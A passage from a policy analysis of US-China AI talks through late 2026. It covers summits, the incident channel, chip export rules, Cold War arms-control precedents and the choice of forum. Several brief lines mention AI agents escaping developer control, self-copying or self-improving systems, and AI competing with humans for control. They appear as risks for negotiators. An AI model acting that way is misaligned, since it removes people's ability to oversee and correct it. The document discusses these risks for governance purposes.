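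Both governments expected talks but described their purpose differently. Bessent described a narrow effort to stop misuse by outsiders, while Guo wanted the two countries to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance. Reports of when the talks would happen and who would lead them did not appear until July. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American side in talks before Xi's visit to Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. On 24 July another Chinese spokesperson confirmed that Beijing was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver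 on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The follow-up to Beijing took place in New York on 20 September, as part of broader trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American one with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The body of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, has only one sentence on AI, which states that the teams held dialogues on the subject but gives no topics or results. The Geneva talks came earlier, so Roytburg's description of the New York talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), is true only of the Trump administration.

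The officials named in public were all responsible for the economy or trade. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned in July that China might again send political figures without enough technical experts. Specialists may have attended in New York, but the public accounts don't mention any.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. According to the Chinese readout, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Bessent had also wanted to discuss misuse in May, so the stated purposes of the talks had moved somewhat closer. Trump was less enthusiastic in public. In its headline for *‘Under human control’* (2026), The Business Times wrote that Xi urges safeguards while Trump "resists curbs".

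The written result was still the most substantial so far. Late on 25 September the administration published a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As summarized by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it announced two things:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next meeting by November
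- a communication channel for AI incidents

China also announced the dialogue and the channel, but kept the term "artificial intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told the network that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs but its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

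The Washington meeting therefore does better on the test than any earlier one. Both sides wrote the commitment down, their accounts agree on the substance, and there was a deadline. Apart from the follow-up, the weakest item is the naming of officials. Bessent had pushed for the channel in New York and was clearly the main American figure, but neither government announced who would run it.

Reports also disagree about whether the dialogue had already begun. Berkowitz writes of the "next" meeting by November, which suggests that New York counted as the first, but the Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) calls the November talks the "first". Anyone judging the dialogue's record therefore can't be sure from these reports that it has met at all.

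The published commitments do not mention superintelligence in the technical sense, or AI systems that build their successors. The closest topic is loss of control, which no agreement covers yet but which could come up in later discussions, at least in the American account. The Express Tribune reports that, according to Bessent, these discussions could cover how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

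### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent described the dialogue most fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to compare ways of evaluating and testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The direct channel would let each country alert the other to serious incidents. He also urged both to "harbor no illusions" about their differences, since their interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

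In the remarks from the speech that The Straits Times quotes, Bessent mostly talked about the future. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the exchange on testing to follow. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet, nevertheless reported that the two countries "have launched" the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

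### Shenzhen, 19 and 20 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China published its readout first, saying that the two sides would cooperate more on AI and draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Xi also told Trump that the key now was to take concrete action on what they had already agreed, Global Times reported.

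Trump made two statements about AI rules on consecutive days that are hard to reconcile. On 19 November he told APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, as quoted by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". On 20 November, at the White House, he worried that it "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

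Trump may have meant "globalist" literally, objecting to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. That would fit his administration's general hostility to global governance, but it doesn't fully reconcile the statements, because he also rejected "anything to control" the technology, and guardrails are a form of control. The statements would fit together better if he meant limits on how armies use AI, with no limits on what companies build. Bessent described an understanding of that kind on the same day, but neither government has confirmed that this is what "joint guardrails" means.

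Trump may also not have decided. In his Fox News interview in May, he called guardrails both impractical and desirable within a few sentences. In November, he claimed for the first time that Xi had agreed. Officials can use that claim as permission to start drafting, but it is not yet an agreement they could carry out.

The pledge on military AI is more specific, but the public knows of it only from Bessent. VOA reported that it was in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent was at the meeting, but he had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. In an interview that AsiaOne quotes at length, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the two sides agree "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second would leave out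 most of what an army does in a day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control is consistent with Bessent's version, but it does not mention military decisions, so the readouts do not match on the pledge. The Lima pledge covered only nuclear weapons, but it was a written promise of human "control". Bessent's word, "involved", is weaker, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

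The leaders thus added two spoken commitments at Shenzhen but no agreed text. It is too early to call either a failure, since the Geneva talks did not take place until six months after Woodside. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also agreed to keep discussing nuclear risks, but that is separate from the AI dialogue.

### Whether the November round took place

As of early December, there was no public confirmation that the Super Intelligence Dialogue had met by its deadline. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the round was still due. The AsiaOne and Global Times accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not describe a session of the dialogue, and a meeting between the presidents would not count as one, even if officials discussed AI around it. The round could have taken place quietly, or late in the month with little publicity, so it is unclear whether the two governments missed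 their deadline.

The trade board that Trump and Xi agreed to create in Beijing took six months to hold its first formal meeting, even though both governments treat trade as a priority. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So a slow start doesn't show that the AI dialogue is an empty promise. But its November round can't count as a follow-up until one of the governments confirms that it took place and on what date.

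### What is scheduled for Miami

The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. The United States and China still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne mentions both trade issues in its report on the meeting, but no AI item. The "joint guardrails" have no announced date, in Miami or elsewhere.

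## What keeps the subject out of leader-level talks, and how to get it in

AI now comes up when the American and Chinese presidents meet, but no public account shows them negotiating over AGI or superintelligence in the technical sense. The reasons range from how each side thinks of the technology to who takes part in the talks. Negotiators faced several of the same difficulties over nuclear weapons, and two Cold War meetings, in Geneva in 1958 and Reykjavik in 1986, suggest how to overcome them.

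### Two pictures of AGI

A president who thinks of AGI as a finish line will consider a proposal to limit it momentous, while one who thinks of AI as a way to make factories more productive will find the same proposal puzzling or suspect a hidden motive.

Trump talks about AI as a race. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," he said in July, as Asia Times (2026) reported. Chinese leaders more often talk about use and access. Xi told a conference in Shanghai the same month that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argued in June that China's advantage lay in having more factories, more uses for AI and owners who watch their costs, and never in building the largest model. In line with this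 emphasis on use, the "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and firms adopt AI.

But Beijing doesn't ignore AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, a leading body of the Communist Party, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so the translation can change how ambitious the leadership sounds. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has named AGI as his company's goal. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that lists the risk of future systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and competing with humans for control.

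Chinese officials and scholars differ about slowing down. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as a way to go faster when he told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't confidently accelerate without working brakes. But Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither speaks for the government, but Xi could hear the case for restraint from eminent Chinese scientists rather than from American companies.

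The two views may also be easier to reconcile than they seem. A leader who considers superintelligence a fantasy gives up little by promising not to build it, as long as the promise can't be extended to the AI his country's factories use. He would still object to inspections, because they would impose a real burden to prevent something he doesn't expect.

### Chips as a bargaining matter

Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. When Washington restricts China's access to those chips and also proposes limits on AI, Beijing sees two restrictions, the first of which binds only China. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI talks.

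The best chip that China can buy under license is the H200, a second-tier product from the American company Nvidia. In May, according to reports that Fudan University cites, Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The American government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with them on the way. By November, AsiaOne reported, Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's wish to build its own chips.

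Then, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a license to sell advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows the center will provide a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. It can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data center starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced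 Computing* (2026).

These two policies don't contradict each other, since both work through licenses, but Beijing could reasonably wonder what Washington is trying to prevent. An H200 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so one buyer's quota of 75,000 H200s comes to about 100 times the rented computing power that triggers the new rule.

The US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry had already complained that the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and had threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Xi still called for coordination on AI risks at the meeting, so although the chip dispute makes AI talks harder, it didn't stop them in this case.

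An obvious bargain would be more chips for China in return for Chinese commitments on AI, but many Americans would oppose it. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urges the administration to reject any agreement that weakens chip controls. More chips would also shrink the American lead, which could make Washington less willing to slow down. The offer is losing value to China, so the longer Washington waits, the less it will get in return. Chinese-made AI chips had more than 41 percent of China's market in 2025, as Fudan University notes, and Harding cites a forecast that lack of computing power will stop constraining Chinese AI within two to three years.

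A more modest bargain would make the controls predictable without loosening them. Washington could warn Beijing before tightening them and avoid issuing new rules in the weeks around a summit. The November rule is an "interim final" rule, open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so the administration could still revise it without appearing to retreat.

### Suspicion on both sides

Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times treat American interest in AI talks as a tactic. The columnist Chen Xia expected at most "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and thought Washington wanted global rules that would hold other countries back permanently. A Global Times commentary argued that the United States, unable to knock China out of the race, was trying to prolong its lead. Such critics could cite Bessent's statement in May that the United States would put its "best practices" and "values"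 into AI models and spread them around the world.

American skeptics see the opposite danger. Harding doubts that guardrails would constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them, and he warns against a stability that restrains the United States while Chinese pressure continues. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, argues that Xi wants time to strengthen his position. Each side therefore suspects the other of using talks to buy time.

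American companies add to the problem. During the Beijing summit in May, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories were exploiting loopholes in the export controls. Four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The two positions are consistent if having a lead makes it safe to slow down, but the Chinese government could see them as a plan to slow everyone's development, especially China's.

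A proposal that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose, as an invented example, that Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Washington is sincere about safety. A sincere Washington would propose a joint slowdown 90 percent of the time, and an insincere one would do so 70 percent of the time because a slowdown preserves its lead. Hearing the proposal should then raise Beijing's belief in American sincerity only from 50 to about 56 percent. If the proposal required the United States to give up so much that an insincere government would make it only 10 percent of the time, while a sincere one still would 90 percent of the time, the belief would rise to 90 percent.

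The United States might make a proposal that requires a sacrifice, such as slowing its own developers first or letting foreign experts observe a test in an American laboratory. China could similarly accept outside testing of its strongest models without asking for chips in return. Offers like these are the hardest to defend at home, even though they are the most convincing abroad.

### Divided governments

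In November the American cabinet quarreled in public over chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had shipped chips to China illegally.

Bessent complained on television that his deputy had been pushing for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, cite unnamed sources who said that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room, and that Lutnick had held back for fear of escalating the trade war with China. The Commerce Department denied that any such conversation took place. Bessent later played down the differences.

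Commerce issued the November chip rule, but according to Katten the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it or directed the drafting. Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump's main negotiator on AI, therefore runs a department that helped produce the measure China most resents. That could be useful, because he can speak with authority about both AI and the chip rule. But his Chinese counterparts have just watched the Treasury and Commerce fight over who controls chip policy, and they can't be sure his promises would bind Commerce. There may be disagreements in Beijing too, but less is publicly known about them.

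Chen had predicted that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious after the midterm elections on 3 November, and the chip rule followed 13 days later. The timing fits his prediction, but there are other possible explanations. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the Nvidia scandal, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January.

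It would help if Trump issued a written order stating who decides on chips when they affect the AI talks. The quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick may flare up again just before the Miami summit, since Lutnick has agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

### Unmatched delegations and full agendas

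Like the delegations in Geneva, the two countries' technical bodies are mismatched. The American government's model-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was set up by the Commerce Department. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and research institutes. If Bessent needs model testers for the dialogue, he may have to ask Commerce Secretary Lutnick for them.

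Other subjects also take up the leaders' time. Harding's brief for the September summit listed seven likely subjects: the relationship as a whole, Taiwan, Iran, trade, technology including AI, detained Americans and election interference. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour, which would give seven subjects under nine minutes each, and interpretation could take up half of that. The Straits Times reported that Trump raised the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear program, the trade balance and sales by American farmers in his opening remarks. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told the paper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could produce early results.

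Trade also has the advantage of a standing body, the Board of Trade created in May, where officials can settle the details of a soybean purchase and bring the leaders a finished text. The Board deals with "non-sensitive goods", which, as Liu notes, appears to exclude AI and advanced chips. AI needs the same preparation, so that the presidents spend their few minutes choosing between written options instead of exchanging general views.

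### Secrecy about capabilities

An official may have to reveal what the country's laboratories can do to explain why superintelligence is urgent. That information could help the other side catch up, or frighten it into going faster. Even showing a model can be risky. A White House memorandum accuses actors mainly based in China of copying American models by "distillation", which means training a new model on an existing one's answers.

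Officials do reveal capabilities when it suits them. In May Bessent predicted a "step-function jump" in forthcoming models from Google and OpenAI and cited the American lead as the reason China wanted to talk. Beijing learns from such a boast that the race is moving fast, but nothing about the danger. It is probably safer to begin with accidents that are already public and methods for testing older models.

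### Scientists before diplomats

Scientists can discuss subjects that no minister wants to be the first to raise. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together senior Western and Chinese researchers, including Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This red line addresses recursive self-improvement more directly than anything the two governments have agreed to.

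Some evidence suggests that unofficial talks can prepare official ones. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University began discussing military AI in 2019, five years before Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. This timing doesn't prove that the earlier talks led to the leaders' statement. Scientists can't commit their governments, and those who agree to attend may be more worried than their colleagues. Their proposals need an official who will take them into the government, as happened with nuclear tests.

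### The Geneva experts of 1958

In the spring of 1958 the Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests and called on the West to do the same. President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether a ban was wise, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone could detect cheating. Eisenhower proposed that experts study detection first, without committing any government to a ban, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted.

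Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Western side, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Eastern one. They reviewed methods of detecting explosions, including sound waves, radioactive debris, earth tremors and radio signals. They concluded that 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, along with inspections of suspicious sites, would have a good chance of detecting explosions as small as one to five kilotons. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty. Talks began on 31 October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from testing from that November until September 1961.

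The agreement on the science then broke down. The experts had relied on data from a single underground explosion. New American tests in October 1958 suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When Washington presented these data in January 1959, Soviet negotiators accused it of undermining a settled result. The dispute moved to on-site inspections. The Soviet Union would accept at most three a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. In 1963 the three governments left that question unresolved and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

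A similar conference on AI could address an equally limited question, such as which dangerous abilities outside testers can reliably find in a model. Participants should agree at the start how to revise their findings, since new models will overturn some of them. Both sides should also send the same mix of scientists and diplomats. In 1958 the Soviet team included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the Western team consisted mostly of scientists.

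The comparison fails in several ways. Training a model doesn't send waves across borders as a nuclear explosion does. Seismologists could share their methods without explaining how to build a bomb, whereas a good test for a dangerous AI ability can help a developer improve that ability. Most people who understand the newest models work for companies. The treaty came five years after the conference, which is a long time in a field that changes within months.

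### A narrow first item, in agreed words

The first agenda item can be small enough for talks to continue when relations worsen. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Other experts suggested that the two sides compare recent incidents and safety practices. Neither side would have to reveal its best system or accept a limit.

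Talks on the small item could end up replacing talks on the large one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Negotiators can reduce this risk by choosing a small item that leads toward the larger one. For example, an AI agent escaping its developer's control during research raises the question of loss of control, which a criminal's use of a chatbot mostly doesn't.

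The two governments also need terms that mean the same thing in both languages. In May they both endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu shows that for Washington this meant manageable competition and economic results, while for Beijing it included respect for China's core interests, above all Taiwan. A joint glossary could prevent similar misunderstandings over "AGI", "incident" and "human control". One model is the 2015 glossary of nuclear terms for the five recognized nuclear powers, produced by a group that China chaired. That glossary didn't lead to arms cuts, and an AI glossary would help only if both governments were willing to use it.

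### Reykjavik, 1986

In September 1986 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a short meeting with President Ronald Reagan to prepare for a full summit. They met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October, less than two weeks after the public announcement, and went much further than their officials had planned.

Gorbachev arrived with a package that would halve both sides' long-range nuclear weapons. Overnight, a group led by the American negotiator Paul Nitze and the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev turned this into limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The leaders also agreed in outline to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. On the last afternoon they discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years, and then all nuclear weapons. Allied governments had no warning, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, visited Reagan the next month to seek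 reassurance.

The deal failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to develop a missile shield. Nobody knew whether it would work. Gorbachev wanted testing confined to laboratories for ten years, because a working shield might let the United States strike first without fearing retaliation. Reagan refused and promised to share the technology. Gorbachev didn't believe him and pointed out that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. An American offer to share the benefits of superintelligence would meet the same objection as long as Washington restricts chip exports.

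In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on intermediate-range missiles to the dispute over the shield, and that December the two countries signed a treaty eliminating those missiles. The ceilings worked out overnight reappeared in the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. The United States never built the shield as Reagan had described it.

Reykjavik shows that leaders can raise subjects their officials would never propose, and that they need specialists nearby to turn an idea into numbers. Nitze and Akhromeyev could do this in one night because their governments had negotiated about these weapons for years. Trump's "joint guardrails" also went beyond any text his officials had published, but no comparable group of specialists has been named to work out the details.

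The comparison has limits here too. In 1986 the unsettled technology was an obstacle to an agreement about missiles, which both sides could count, so Gorbachev could set it aside. Negotiators on superintelligence can't do the same because the unsettled technology is what they are negotiating about. Reagan and Gorbachev also commanded the weapons they were discussing, while companies own most advanced AI. Negotiators can still set aside the dispute over chips and tariffs.

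### Keeping AI apart from trade, with someone in charge

China has suspended talks on shared dangers before to protest other disputes. It suspended climate and military talks in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. An arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion was awaiting White House review in September, according to Harding. The two presidents could declare that AI risk talks will continue through disputes over Taiwan, chips or tariffs, so that Beijing could suspend them only by openly breaking a promise.

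Separating AI from trade talks is risky because trade is the part of the relationship that both leaders reliably make time for, and the trade negotiators already meet. If AI leaves their agenda without getting a channel of its own, the two governments may stop discussing it.

Each president could therefore name one senior official for AI risk, with technical staff and direct access to the president. The climate envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua are a precedent. Their talks stopped in 2022 but resumed within months, and led to a joint statement just before the Woodside summit. The AI dialogue that began in Geneva had no such envoys, and it lapsed when the American administration changed. An envoy would achieve little if the rest of the government ignored them, so each should also have a say in chip decisions that affect the talks.

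### Signs that an agenda item is only decorative

Some warning signs are visible before the leaders meet. If nobody has exchanged a draft, the leaders will probably only exchange opinions. If neither delegation includes anyone who has tested an advanced model, nobody can turn those opinions into a workable text at the meeting. An agenda item called "AI" with no question attached is another warning sign, because leaders can discuss it without deciding anything.

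Repetition is another sign. Xi made the same call for human control of AI in Washington and in Shenzhen, as ABC News and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported. The principle is sensible, but repeating it adds little unless officials have worked out what it requires in the meantime.

If an agenda item on AI passes through both governments without an argument, it probably requires nothing of either. The lack of objections at home is the clearest sign, because any agreement that changes how someone builds or uses AI will inconvenience a company, an army or a ministry, and they will usually complain.

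## Choosing the parties and the forum

A government that wants an agreement has to decide which states must sign it before deciding where to hold the talks. Adding parties makes the agreement more widely accepted, but each added government can refuse, delay or weaken the text.

Suppose every government has an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that two governments both accept is 90 percent. For all 21 members of the G20 it is 34 percent, and for all 193 members of the United Nations it is about 1 in 20,000. This helps explain why groups that need unanimity tend to settle on texts that require little. Real governments don't decide independently, though, since many would follow Washington or Beijing, and the UN General Assembly can act by majority vote.

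| Forum | Who must consent | Likely speed | Legitimacy | Results on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China deal, later opened to others | Two presidents | Weeks or months, once both want it | Low at first | A dialogue, an incident channel and statements on military AI |
| Group of allies | The members, above all the US | Months | Good among members, poor in Beijing | A voluntary code for developers |
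| G20 | All 21 members | About a year | Fairly high | Non-binding principles |
| United Nations | Most of the General Assembly, or the Security Council's five permanent members and four others | Years for a treaty, days for a Council resolution | Highest | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
| AI summits | Each state that signs | Six months to a year | Depends on who signs | Declarations and company promises |
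| Middle powers | The coalition's members | Untested | Moderate | Mostly proposals |

### A deal between two, opened to the rest

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the partial test ban treaty. They then opened it to other states, and more than 100 joined. China denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly. China and France both stayed out and tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for years afterward.

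An AI deal could follow the same order. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mostly in the United States and China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out, so an agreement between those two would cover most of the work that could soon lead to superintelligence. They wouldn't need to trust each other first. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says its unofficial talks with Chinese experts survived because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

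The weakness is legitimacy, because other governments would have no say in a text they might later be pressed to sign. They could also suspect the two leaders of protecting their own position, as China did in 1963.

The Security Council offers a quick way to extend part of such a deal. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and states did not have to ratify it. A similar resolution could serve Bessent's aim of keeping advanced models from criminals and terrorists. Russia, Britain and France could each veto it, and some governments would object, as some did in 2004, to 15 states making law for everyone else.

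### A group of allies

Allies can usually agree faster than rivals because they already share intelligence and have similar legal systems. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. That interest had faded by the group's 2025 summit in Alberta, where Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found the governance of leading AI models mostly absent. The leaders' statement on AI dealt mainly with growth and adoption.

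Allies are better suited to practical cooperation than to limiting development. Burnham used his September visit to the UN to announce an AI alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Such an alliance can work without China. But an allied limit on development would restrain American companies and leave Chinese ones free, so anyone who opposes a unilateral American halt would have nearly the same reason to oppose an allied limit.

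### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members account for 85 percent of the world's economic output and two-thirds of its population, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. They include the United States, China and most other countries with a serious AI industry, so the G20 is about the smallest existing group that contains the two rivals and can fairly claim to speak for other countries.

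According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Manchester Compact that Burnham wants the group to adopt has four guardrails: AI that does what people want and that people can stop, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good.

Some of the guardrails are closer to ready than others. Governments could require incident reports and independent checks within a year or so. But no developer can yet guarantee that an advanced model does what people want, as the AI Security Institute had just told Burnham. Requiring that guarantee is a research goal unless the compact also forbids developers to build or release systems without it, which Burnham has not proposed.

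Work on the compact would start under the British presidency once the institute has published its draft standards, and leaders would adopt it in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* reported that Burnham acknowledged the world can't wait until then to act. Ministers could agree on incident reporting earlier that year and leave harder questions to the leaders.

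His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the General Assembly that small G20 working groups settled principles that each country then put into effect. The G20 did move quickly. Its leaders first met in November 2008, and by April 2009 they had created the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the world's financial system. But the crisis had already cost every member money, finance ministries had long worked together through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and the United States wanted the new board.

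Today the United States wants the opposite for AI. In September it prepared to ask G20 members not to establish any new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (IANS, 2026) reported that it also warned them against what it called an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves products before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Canada signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

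All G20 members then endorsed an American text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), at a meeting in North Carolina, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The principles are non-binding and never mention AI by name. Under them, members are to rely on existing law where they can, limit new rules to "novel considerations" and preserve national sovereignty. The accompanying G20 ministers' statement covers AI, mostly in public services, jobs and trade, but not AGI or superintelligence.

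Neither document contains Washington's request that members create no new bodies, so Burnham can propose one without contradicting what the G20 has signed, although he would need American consent. Building on the existing text would be easier. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control is a novel consideration by any ordinary reading, and the principles support international technical standards and voluntary cooperation. A compact that relied on national testing institutes and existing standards organizations would avoid the American objection to new bodies.

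Such a compact would depend on those institutes being able to do the work. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain presents itself as an "honest broker" because of its ties to the EU, the United States and China. Its testing institute is an asset. But Beijing may doubt Britain's impartiality, since Britain is an American ally and has just announced an AI alliance with Washington. Burnham wants Xi to attend the G20 summit in Manchester but won't invite Putin, according to NV's *Британия исключила участие Путина в саммите G20 в Манчестере в следующем году*. Lower-level Russian officials could still come, so Russia would keep its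 power to block a consensus, but with Putin excluded it would have less reason to help.

The G20's earlier record supports modest expectations. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analyzed 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition or rivalry in the passages on AI governance. He considers this a sign of real cooperation, but members may equally have avoided whatever divided them, since their main achievement was a set of non-binding principles in 2019. The United States then skipped the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration (Atlantic Council, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). The other members adopted the declaration anyway, but a text on frontier AI without the United States would not cover many of the companies developing it.

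### The United Nations

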